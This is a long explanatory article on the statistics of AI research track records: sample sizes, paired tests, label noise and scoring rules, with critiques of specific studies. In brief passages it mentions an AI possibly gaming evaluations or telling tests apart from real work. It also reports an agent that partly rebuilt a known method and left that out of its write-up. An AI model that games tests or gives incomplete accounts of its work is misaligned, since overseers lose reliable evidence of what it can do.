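# How many resolved questions an AI research track record needs

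## What a research track record is meant to show

A research track record is the set of all the answers a forecaster, whether a person or an AI system, gave to questions about research before anyone knew the outcomes, scored against what then happened. Each entry is a resolved question, meaning one whose answer has since become known, for example because someone ran the experiment. People deciding how far to rely on an AI system's research judgment can compare its record with those of strong human researchers. Such a comparison can mislead in several ways, the most basic being that it contains too few questions to tell skill from luck.

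### Why research judgment needs a test

AI systems already do a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own coding agents, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks agents finish unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers can usually tell fairly soon whether such a task went well. The choice of which line of research to pursue for the next year is harder to check, because the feedback comes late or not at all.

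In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) considers the most extreme form of this delegation, where AIs do virtually all the work of making their successors safe, managing other risks and choosing strategy. He argues that such AIs need good judgment even in areas where feedback is poor or absent, since much of that work lies there. He suggests the level of top human experts as a reasonable target. He names four well-known researchers who disagree a great deal with one another, and thinks judgment comparable to any of theirs would probably be enough.

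This is awkward to test because people may need months or years to check a multi-year conceptual project. Greenblatt therefore looks for tasks that draw on similar abilities but have answers people can verify. Examples are forecasting on data withheld from the AI, reproducing past results in a field that humans know well (with the training data controlled), and reproducing a research group's unpublished findings. He would rather not train the AI on forecasting beforehand, because good forecasts would then be evidence of a trained ability and weaker evidence of how the AI approaches hard tasks in general. He sets aside the possibility that the AI deliberately games the tests, which he thinks needs separate work. Even without that problem, he does not expect the tests to provide high assurance.

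In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Josh Clymer (2025) proposes a similar test while answering an objection. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The objection, which Clymer attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, is "garbage-in, garbage-out": human graders do not know how to do this research, so an AI that learns from their grades will learn their mistakes. Clymer replies that graders only have to recognise good ways of improving one's beliefs, and that developers should then check whether the training worked. For example, developers could withhold all training data from after 2020 and see whether the agents forecast better than humans and discover the key results of major research fields.

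This answers part of the objection, because the outcome of an experiment does not depend on a grader's taste. One commenter on Clymer's post was unconvinced, arguing that an AI could tell original research apart from work that humans already know how to evaluate, unless developers restricted its knowledge so severely that it might be useless for many kinds of research. The record also covers only questions that resolved, while the decisions it is meant to inform often depend on questions that never will. A later section discusses this problem.

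### What makes a question resolvable

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two training methods will score higher on a benchmark. One method may win on one run and lose on the next, so the question can't be resolved until the laboratory specifies the benchmark version, the model, the computing budget, the number of runs to average and what happens in a tie.

Whether a published effect replicates is harder to settle. A second team might find an effect in the same direction but half the size, and two honest readers could then disagree about whether it replicated. Someone has to write down the rule first, for instance that the new study must have a stated sample size and find a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

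A forecaster might also predict an experiment's score, such as a model's accuracy after a given training run. The forecast can be a single number, a range, or the probability that the score exceeds, say, 70%. The person keeping the record must choose the form in advance.

In all these cases somebody must also run the experiment, which biases any track record towards research that is cheap and quick enough to finish.

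An AI's track record must also distinguish judgment from memory. A language model learns from text that runs up to some date, its training cutoff, so if an outcome became public before then, a right answer may come from memory. Counting only questions whose outcomes became known after the cutoff removes the most obvious source of this problem, but not every source. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that stated cutoffs are only a rough guide and that models' answers appear to reflect some later events.

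*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models had never seen the paper. By the time the experiment's write-up was ready, there were newer models whose training data probably included it. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It also searched the starting code for that name, but Astra's own write-up never mentioned the method. Anyone who saw only the score would have credited Astra with an invention.

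The condition limits the number of usable questions. A model with a recent cutoff can be tested on only a few months of outcomes. Clymer's proposal to withhold everything since 2020 would provide years of outcomes, but developers would have to train a model specially for the purpose.

### Noise, intervals and power

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 58 heads. Another 100 tosses would give a different share of heads. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of that share over many repetitions, so it measures how much the share typically varies. For a share p out of n tosses it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 48% to 68%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. This one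 contains 50%, so 58 heads do not rule out a fair coin.

The *significance level* is the rate of false alarms that the tester accepts, by convention 5%. Over 100 tosses, a fair coin's share of heads has a standard error of 5 points, so the tester calls the coin biased if the share is more than 9.8 points from 50%, which means at least 60 heads or at most 40. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a stated size. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives at least 60 heads in about 54% of 100-toss tests. With 100 tosses, the tester would therefore miss a bias of this size nearly half the time. Reaching the conventional power of 80% takes about 200 tosses.

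The same arithmetic applies to an AI that answers questions with two equally likely answers. If it is right 60% of the time, it must answer about 200 of them before a test will reliably distinguish its results from guessing.

Comparing two forecasters needs a slightly more general formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language models. Give both forecasters the same questions and take the difference between their scores on each one. This is a paired comparison. If d is the difference on a single question, the average of d over n questions has a standard error of √(Var(d)/n). The average must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant in a two-sided 5% test. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true mean difference, δ, must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Squaring and solving for n gives

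n ≈ 7.85 × Var(d) / δ²

For the coin, the variance per toss is at most 0.25 and the difference from chance is 0.10, so n is 7.85 × 0.25/0.01, or 197 after rounding up. Miller's example requires 969 questions to detect a true gap of 3 percentage points, with scores between 0 and 1 and a variance of 1/9 for the per-question difference. Because the formula divides by δ², halving the gap would quadruple the number of questions required.

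Scoring both forecasters on the same questions also reduces the number of questions needed. In Miller's example, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Taking the difference on each question removes that shared variation. If each forecaster answered a separate set of questions, the variance would be 1/6 instead of 1/9, and each would need to answer 1,454 questions.

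Asking the AI each question several times and averaging the results reduces the randomness in its answers, but not the luck of which questions are in the set. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. On the same assumptions, unlimited repetition would lower it only to 6.6.

Real evaluations are about as noisy as the coin. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, took public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across draws, so one draw gives a system's score only to within about 14 points either way. Leaderboards often don't show this noise. In a re-analysis that accompanies *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, a third of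 the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

If anything, the formula is optimistic for short records. It assumes the average follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation only with enough questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that the usual error bars tend to be much too small with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they recommend other methods for samples that small. The formula also assumes the questions are independent, which research questions often are not.

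### Four claims that need different amounts of evidence

"The AI has good research judgment" can mean at least four things, and a record long enough to support one of them may be far too short for another. Suppose an AI is right on 65% of two-way questions, a typical expert on 58%, and the best experts on 62%. Assume a variance of 0.25 throughout. For two forecasters, this means roughly that one is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the questions.

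| Claim | Distance the test must detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance (50%) | 15 points | 88 |
| Not worse than a typical expert by more than 5 points | 12 points | 137 |
| Better than a typical expert | 7 points | 401 |
| Better than the best experts | 3 points | 2,181 |

Showing that an AI beats chance takes the fewest resolved questions, but it is the least useful result, since nobody would hand over a research programme on that basis. Showing that it beats the best experts takes many more, because the better the human, the smaller the gap to detect. This also requires knowing who the best experts are, which is itself a problem.

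A track record supports the claim that an AI is "not worse" than experts only if the whole confidence interval for the AI's score minus the experts' lies above the margin, here −5 points. Finding no significant difference is not enough, though people often conclude from it that the two are equally good, because a test with 20 questions will rarely find a significant difference between anybody. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that the data happen to satisfy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds that the researchers set in advance.

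This claim can also require many questions. The table's figure is only 137 because the AI's true lead over the typical expert is 7 points. With the same margin, the claim would require 785 questions if the AI were exactly as good as the typical expert, and 2,181 if it were 2 points worse, which is still within the margin.

The right claim depends on the decision. Clymer's check for superhuman forecasts is the kind of claim that takes the most questions to support. Greenblatt asks for AIs that are competitive with top experts, which is closer to "not worse than the best experts by more than a margin". With the same 5-point margin, the imaginary AI would need 307 questions to show that, about a seventh as many as it needs to show that it is better. The weaker claim is probably enough for someone deciding whether to delegate, provided they can accept that margin.

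### How little some current evidence contains

Some of the most careful recent studies of AI research ability rest on one or two questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up or remember the findings, and the paper's authors graded the result as they would a conference submission. The team used two papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when tabular data have changed. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing time for experiments. The reviewers rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

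The five runs were two pilots, two main runs and a repeat of one question with a different model. To estimate how often agents succeed, though, the sample is two questions, because rerunning a question does not widen the range of questions. An agent that could produce publishable answers to three in four such questions would still fail twice in a row one time in 16, so the two failures alone rule out very little. Kirgis and colleagues list the small sample among their limitations. The reviews and logs are better evidence, because they show that neither paper came close to being publishable and that the same faults recurred, such as dropping a promising hypothesis after a small, weak experiment.

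They also asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and these predictions form a very short human track record. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen.

Epoch AI's experiment tested models on one question, the rediscovery of SDPO. Of the two models that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. Owen and Bye describe the results as early and plan to repeat the exercise. For now, the variation between questions can't be estimated, because the usual formula for variance divides by n − 1, which is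 zero when n is 1.

These studies used few questions because each one took thousands of dollars of computing and, in the shadow evaluations, days of an expert's time. Predicting an experiment's result costs far less than running the experiment, so studies of prediction have been able to use many more questions.

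## Counting right and wrong answers

In the simplest track record, every answer is either right or wrong, and the score is accuracy, the share of right answers. Questions such as "which of these two methods will do better?" suit this scoring well, and several of the main tests of AI research judgment use them.

### From two accuracies to McNemar's test

Suppose an AI answers n questions and an expert answers n different questions of the same kind. An accuracy p measured on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Luck in one set has no bearing on luck in the other, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances. Putting that sum into the formula for 80% power gives, for each side,

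n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

If the AI is right 65% of the time and the expert 60%, the bracket is 0.2275 + 0.24 and δ is 0.05, so each needs 1,468 questions.

Now let both answer the same questions. On some questions both are right and on others both are wrong, and neither kind tells us who is better. Only the questions that exactly one side gets right matter. Write b for the number that only the AI gets right and c for the number that only the expert gets right. If the two are equally good, each of these b + c questions is like the toss of a fair coin, and b should come to about half of them. The test of whether it does is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947:

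z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the AI alone is right on 50 of 200 questions and the expert alone is right on 30, z is 20/√80, or 2.24, so the AI's 10-point lead is significant. The other 120 questions don't affect z. When b + c is small, calculating the exact coin-toss probability is safer. If the two sides differ on only five questions, no result can be significant, because a fair coin would produce a five-to-zero split in one direction or the other about 6% of the time.

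To plan a test, let D be the share of questions that exactly one side gets right. The difference on a single question is 1 or −1 on those and 0 on the rest, so its variance is D − δ². The δ² is usually small enough to drop, which makes the answer slightly too large:

n ≈ 7.85 × D / δ²

| True gap | Same questions, sides differ on 20% | Same questions, sides differ on 40% | Separate questions, for each side |
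|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 628 | 1,256 | 1,504 |
| 10 points | 157 | 314 | 373 |
| 15 points | 70 | 140 | 164 |

The last column assumes accuracies centred on 60%. If the AI and the expert answer the same 314 questions and the AI's true accuracy is 10 points higher, exactly one of them is right on about 126 questions. The AI is right on about 79 of those and the expert on about 47.

D is hard to know in advance. When a question has only two possible answers, the two sides' scores differ exactly when their answers differ. Two forecasters who are each right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, give different answers on 48% of questions. Shared mistakes lower this figure, so 40% describes an AI and an expert who find a few of the same questions hard.

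Language models have more mistakes in common with one another. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two designs on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, and the paired design needed fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15. In the 40% column above, the saving is only a factor of 1.2. Someone planning to compare an AI with people should not count on the larger saving without evidence that the two make the same mistakes. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) treats McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same data, and likewise shows that power rises with the rate at which they agree.

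Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in calculating this number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between the two sets of scores, the test needs 1,028 questions. Several common calculations for separate groups, such as G\*Power's for a two-proportion z-test, give 736 per group. Multiplying this by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the pairing gives 515, about half the number needed, because the 736 uses the variance of one forecaster's score, while the difference between two scores includes the variance of both.

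A significant result can also come from a test that was too small. Two open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differed by 0.46 points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions, a gap that was just significant by McNemar's test (p = 0.049). Kotawala calculates that the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably. The same is true of any result that only just reaches significance. Its gap is 1.96 standard errors, which is 70% of the 2.80 needed for reliable detection, and the number of questions needed scales with the square of the number of standard errors.

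### Predicting which research idea works

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a large set of two-way research questions from papers at leading AI conferences. They used a language model to extract each paper's research goal, competing methods and results, then told it to summarize each method without including any results. For older methods used as baselines, the model worked from the original publications, because authors often describe competing methods briefly and sometimes unfairly.

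They paired methods only within the same paper, since two papers may use different settings. The winner of a pair is the method that did better on more of the benchmarks, and they discarded ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. They built their system on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a training cutoff of 1 June 2024, and every test pair includes at least one method published after that date.

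The system is GPT-4.1, which Wen and colleagues trained further on the 6,000 older pairs and gave a search tool that finds and summarises related papers from before the cutoff. It picked the winner in 77% of the 1,585 test pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 79%. The extra training made a real difference, since GPT-4.1 with only the search tool scored about 52%. Training the model on its own written-out reasoning did not help.

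Wen and colleagues calculated the 52% by asking about each pair twice, with the order of the two ideas swapped, and giving credit only if the model chose the right idea both times. A follow-up study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), gives 25% as the score for random guessing under this rule. A model that always picks the first idea scores zero. Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model with some judgment and a strong preference for whichever idea comes first could also score 52%. The human experts gave one answer per pair, so the rule, if anything, puts the AI at a disadvantage.

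A high score could also come from surface cues, for example if winning ideas tend to have longer descriptions. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which did little to mislead the system. They also had a language model propose other possible cues and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the cue pointed to the winner and 69% when it did not. The system seems to rely on such cues somewhat, but it does well without them. These tests do not rule out an effect from other cues.

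The system's 77% accuracy on 1,585 pairs leaves little doubt that it beats chance at this task. Some of the pairs come from the same paper and so are not independent, but the system would still beat chance after a large correction for that. Nobody asked researchers to answer the same pairs, so the 77% alone can't show whether the system is better than they are.

### Forty-five pairs and twenty-five experts

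For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues chose 45 test pairs on five topics in natural language processing, such as reasoning and alignment. They recruited 25 researchers, five to a topic, 68% of whom had published on the topic they judged. The researchers spent nine minutes on each answer on average. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the AI system was right on 64.4%. Wen and colleagues describe this as beating the experts by a large margin.

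In whole numbers, the AI got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22. If the AI and the experts had answered separate sets of 45 questions, the 15.6-point gap would have a standard error of about 10.3 points. That gives a z of about 1.5, well short of 1.96, and a confidence interval from about −5 to +36 points.

Both sides answered the same pairs, so McNemar's test is the right one. It uses b, the number of pairs only the AI got right, and c, the number only the other side got right. The AI's lead of seven means b − c = 7, but the test also needs b + c, which the paper does not report. The p-value in the table is the probability of a split at least this uneven if a fair coin decided each of the b + c pairs.

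| Pairs on which the two sides differ | Only the AI right | Only the experts right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 23 | 15 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 39 | 23 | 16 | 0.34 |

Given their scores, the AI and the experts could differ on as few as 7 pairs or as many as 39. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 23, and the result would be far from significant.

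The exact test would be significant only if the AI and the experts' majority differed on no more than nine of the 45 pairs, and so agreed on at least 80% of them. The paper reports that individual experts agreed with their own panel's majority 75% of the time, even though their own votes counted towards it. The AI would therefore have had to agree with the panel more often than the panel's members did. That seems unlikely for a system trained in such a different way, so the difference is probably not significant. The AI may well be better than these experts, but 45 pairs are too few to show it.

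Wen and colleagues also report a higher human score of 60%, or 27 pairs, which uses the best expert on each topic. The AI got two more pairs right. The 60% overstates the experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues chose the best experts using the same questions that counted toward the score.

Comparing the experts' 48.9% with the system's 77% on the full test set doesn't help either. The experts' score comes from 45 pairs that the paper calls a challenging subset, and the system did markedly worse on those pairs than on the rest. The experts might have done better on the rest too.

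The pairs needed for a larger test already exist, and having experts answer them would not take much time. If the two sides differ on half the pairs, detecting a true gap of 15.6 points takes about 163 pairs. With five experts per pair and nine minutes per answer, that is roughly 120 hours of expert time, compared with about 34 hours for the original 45 pairs. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take 393 pairs and about 300 hours.

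New questions take much more work to resolve. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on ideas that had never appeared in public, half written by people and half by an AI agent, so the model could not have read the results. For an earlier study, researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Comparing each idea with its baseline and dropping ties left 33 pairs, and the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. The interval runs from about 47% to 80%, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. If the system's true accuracy on such ideas is 63.6%, it would take about 106 ideas, or some 11,000 hours of work, to show that it beats a coin. Nobody measured how well people do on these pairs either.

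The follow-up has the same gap. Mule and colleagues collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on most of them. It was right on 77.1% of 869 test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Because those test pairs come from the same years as the training pairs, Mule and colleagues made a second set of 705 pairs from other fields and from papers dated 2024 or later. On that set, the small model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0% when only consistent answers were credited.

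Another version of the small model reached 49.1% on the second set, getting 22 more pairs right than GPT-5. That difference would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 125 of the 705 pairs. Mule and colleagues do not report how many such pairs there were, and they have no human score on either set.

### What wrong labels cost

All of this takes the recorded answers as correct. Suppose instead that a share e of them is wrong at random. A forecaster who is right with probability p then matches the recorded answer with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which simplifies to e + p(1 − 2e). In the gap between two forecasters the first e cancels, and a true gap of δ shrinks to δ(1 − 2e). On a two-way question a wrong label hands the point to the wrong side without changing whether the sides differ, so D stays the same. The number of questions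 needed therefore rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2e)²

If 10% of labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 points looks like 8 points, and the test needs 56% more questions (491 instead of 314 in the 40% column of the first table). If 20% are wrong, it needs 873 questions.

Wen and colleagues paid 16 students to check the extracted pairs against the original papers. A student earned $5 for each pair but lost $3 to a second student if that student found a mistake. The most common error was about whether a higher or lower score was better. A high attack success rate, for instance, is good for a method of attacking a model but bad for a method of defending it. Over four rounds of cross-checking, each on 400 pairs drawn at random, the share of labels that reviewers found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. An error rate of 11% raises the required number of questions by 64%, and one of 2.5% raises it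 by 11%. For a 10-point gap, the lower error rate reduces the requirement from 517 questions to 348.

The formula assumes that errors are random, but some may not be. The students checked only the test pairs. If the extraction made the same kind of mistake throughout, the system could have learned it from the 6,000 unchecked training pairs and been marked right wherever a test label contained it. Because 2.5% of the labels were wrong, this could account for at most 2.5 points of the system's 77% score.

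An accurately copied result can still be a poor label. If one method beats another only slightly on one benchmark, running the experiment again might reverse the order. Wen and colleagues take the majority over at least three benchmarks, which gives some protection. Mule and colleagues label each benchmark separately and sort their pairs by how far apart the two results were. Their trained model was right on 71% of the closest pairs and 86% of those about twice as far apart. Close pairs are presumably both harder to predict and more often mislabelled, and we can't separate the two effects from these scores.

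### When the answer is an expert's preference

For many research decisions, nobody will run the experiment, and the nearest thing to an answer is what good researchers think. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark built at Anthropic from such judgments. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. Other researchers agreed with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. These are not resolved questions in the strict sense, because nobody carried out the proposals.

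Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept the revised judgments in which a researcher expressed strong confidence, which raised agreement to 68%. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs.

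Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, scored 60% on 92 pairs. The interval around that score runs from about 50% to 70%, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The human figure of 77% comes from the 85 pairs where the other researchers' scores were not tied, and its interval runs from about 69% to 86%. A stricter estimate using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals gives 83%, but it covers just 50 pairs.

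Baig and colleagues break down Fable 5's results by whether most of the other researchers agreed with the recorded preference, which allows a rough McNemar's test. The majority agreed with it in 63 pairs, and Fable 5 matched it in 64% of those. The majority disagreed with it in 16 pairs, and Fable 5 matched it in 56% of those. So only the majority matched the recorded preference on about 23 pairs, and only Fable 5 did on about 9, which gives a z of about 2.5 and an exact p-value of 0.02. Fable 5 and the majority differ on 32 of the 79 pairs, or 41%.

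The researchers are ahead on this count, but the p-value overstates the evidence because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals. Four proposals appear ten times each. In the 52 pairs without those four, Fable 5 scores 62% and the researchers about 70%. Detecting a true gap of 8 points would take about 490 pairs.

The 77% also gives some idea of the label noise. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and the researcher who labeled it and the one who checked it are equally likely to get it wrong, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.77, which gives an error rate of about 13%. Correcting for that raises Fable 5's score from 60% to about 64% and the researchers' from 77% to 87%. The noise would also raise the number of pairs needed by about 80%. The labels are probably somewhat better than this, because they come from researchers who were strongly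 confident, while the checks come from researchers with any level of confidence.

It is less clear that each pair has a right answer. Baig and colleagues had a model classify the causes of 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of earlier work, both of which are errors. In another 23% the researchers expected different results from a technique, which an experiment could settle. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and it is hard to say who is wrong about that. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends a good deal on how well it matches that person's taste.

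With labels of this kind, an AI with better judgment than the researchers would lose a point every time it was right and they were wrong. That could happen often, since the experts who judged the 45 pairs for Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at predicting which idea would work. A high score on TASTE would show that an AI shares experienced researchers' preferences, but not that its judgment is better than theirs. Such a score would still be useful to someone who wants a substitute for the researchers' feedback.

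The models in TASTE gave a probability for each pair of proposals, but the benchmark counted only which proposal had the higher probability. A model that gave the right proposal a 51% chance therefore earned the same credit as one that gave it 95%.

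## Scoring probabilities and telling skill from luck

Someone deciding whether to spend a month of computing time on a new method needs to know how likely it is to work. Probability scores measure how well a forecaster estimates that likelihood. They also let us calculate how much of the difference between two forecasters' records could be due to luck. For records of ordinary length, luck could account for much of it.

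### Two scores that reward honesty

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. The forecaster who says 80% scores 0.22 if the answer is yes and 1.61 if it is no.

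Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true probability of a yes and q the forecast. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Nobody knows p, but the algebra is the same if the forecaster's own belief replaces p. For the log score, the slope of the expected score is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is also zero only when q equals p.

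Accuracy lacks this property. Suppose an AI faces ten questions and believes each has a 60% chance of a yes. It gets the same accuracy whether it says 60% or 99%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes such a score as proper but not strictly proper, because honest probabilities get the best expected score but exaggerated ones can match it. If people find confident answers more impressive, the AI's developers have a reason to make it exaggerate.

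A prize for passing a threshold is worse, because it can reward exaggeration even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the AI wins a prize if its average Brier score on the ten questions is 0.19 or lower. If it honestly says 60% each time, it needs at least nine yeses to win, which has a 4.6% chance. If it says 80% each time, it needs only eight, which has a 16.7% chance. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28, but the prize doesn't depend on that. A laboratory that deploys an AI only if its forecasting score passes a threshold gives the AI's developers the same incentive to exaggerate.

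MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes this happening in a football prediction tournament at the University of York's mathematics department. MacKay was leading with a few matches to go, and protected his lead by switching to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He concludes that a forecaster's reward should be proportional to the score, and that players should submit all their forecasts in advance.

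Even a natural-looking score can be improper. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) give the example of scoring by the absolute rather than squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.48 by forecasting 60% and 0.40 by forecasting 100%.

### How the two scores treat confident errors

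The two scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1.00 | infinite |

The Brier score is nearly the same for a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 1% chance as for one who gave it 0.1%. The log score, with natural logarithms, adds 2.3 to the penalty each time that probability falls by a factor of ten.

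A single question can therefore dominate a record that uses the log score. In 2024 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament for AI bots and ranked them with a score built from log scores. One bot gave a song a 1% chance of winning a music award, while the median bot gave it 62%. The song won, and the bot lost 383 points. The bot ranked 40th on the bots' leaderboard, but it had the highest score of any bot on the questions that Metaculus's professional forecasters also answered, which did not include the one about the song.

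The Brier and log scores also penalize small errors differently. An error of size d adds d² to the expected Brier score, whatever the true probability p is. It adds about d²/(2p(1 − p)) to the expected log score, so an error of one percentage point adds about five times as much when p is 5% as when it is 50%.

The Brier and log scores can even rank two forecasters differently. Suppose the true probability is 5%, one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%. The first forecast is closer and gets the better Brier score, with an expected penalty of 0.0016 against 0.0025, measured relative to a forecast of 5%. The second gets the better log score, with a penalty of 0.017 against 0.041 on the same basis, because it is off by a factor of two and the first is off by a factor of five. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) works out the conditions under which this happens.

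The right score depends on how much harm a confident error would do. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that for a rare event, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, a forecaster who rules it out beats one who says 0.3%. They suggest the log score when overconfidence could endanger lives, as in deciding when to raise an alarm. The same argument applies to research questions about rare but serious failures.

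The log and Brier scores also differ when a question has more than two possible outcomes, because the Brier score then depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. In MacKay's example of a football match with three possible outcomes, one forecaster gives the eventual outcome 55% and the others 45% and 0%, while a second gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The first forecaster gets the better log score for giving the eventual outcome a higher probability, but the second gets the better Brier score for dividing the rest more evenly. This could matter for questions such as whether method A wins, method B wins or they tie, but it can't happen with yes-or-no questions.

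Either score works for most yes-or-no research questions. Anyone using the log score should forbid forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%, because a single wrong one gets an infinite penalty, which makes the whole record worthless. This happened to some players who made such forecasts near the end of York's tournament, after it had switched to log scores.

### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

A Brier score of 0.22 could come from a forecaster who knows little and admits it, or from one who knows more and exaggerates. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to tell them apart. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and let f be the share of yes answers over all N questions. In group k, let N_k be the number of questions, q_k the stated probability and f_k the share of yes answers. Then

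Brier score = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ N_k(f_k − f)² + (1/N) Σ N_k(q_k − f_k)²

The first term is the *uncertainty*, which depends only on the questions. The second is the *resolution*, which measures how well the forecaster separates questions that turn out yes from those that turn out no. Higher resolution is better, so this term is subtracted. The third is the *reliability*, which measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Despite the name, lower reliability is better, and a forecaster with a low value is well calibrated.

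Suppose an AI forecasts 200 questions. It gives 100 of them an 80% chance of yes, and 70 resolve yes. It gives the other 100 a 20% chance, and 30 resolve yes. Half of all the questions resolve yes, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Each group's share of yes outcomes is 20 points from the overall share, which gives a resolution of 0.04. It is also 10 points from the AI's stated probability, which gives a reliability of 0.01. The score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.22. With better calibration, the AI would have said 70% and 30% and scored 0.21. To score lower than that, it would have needed to know more about the individual questions.

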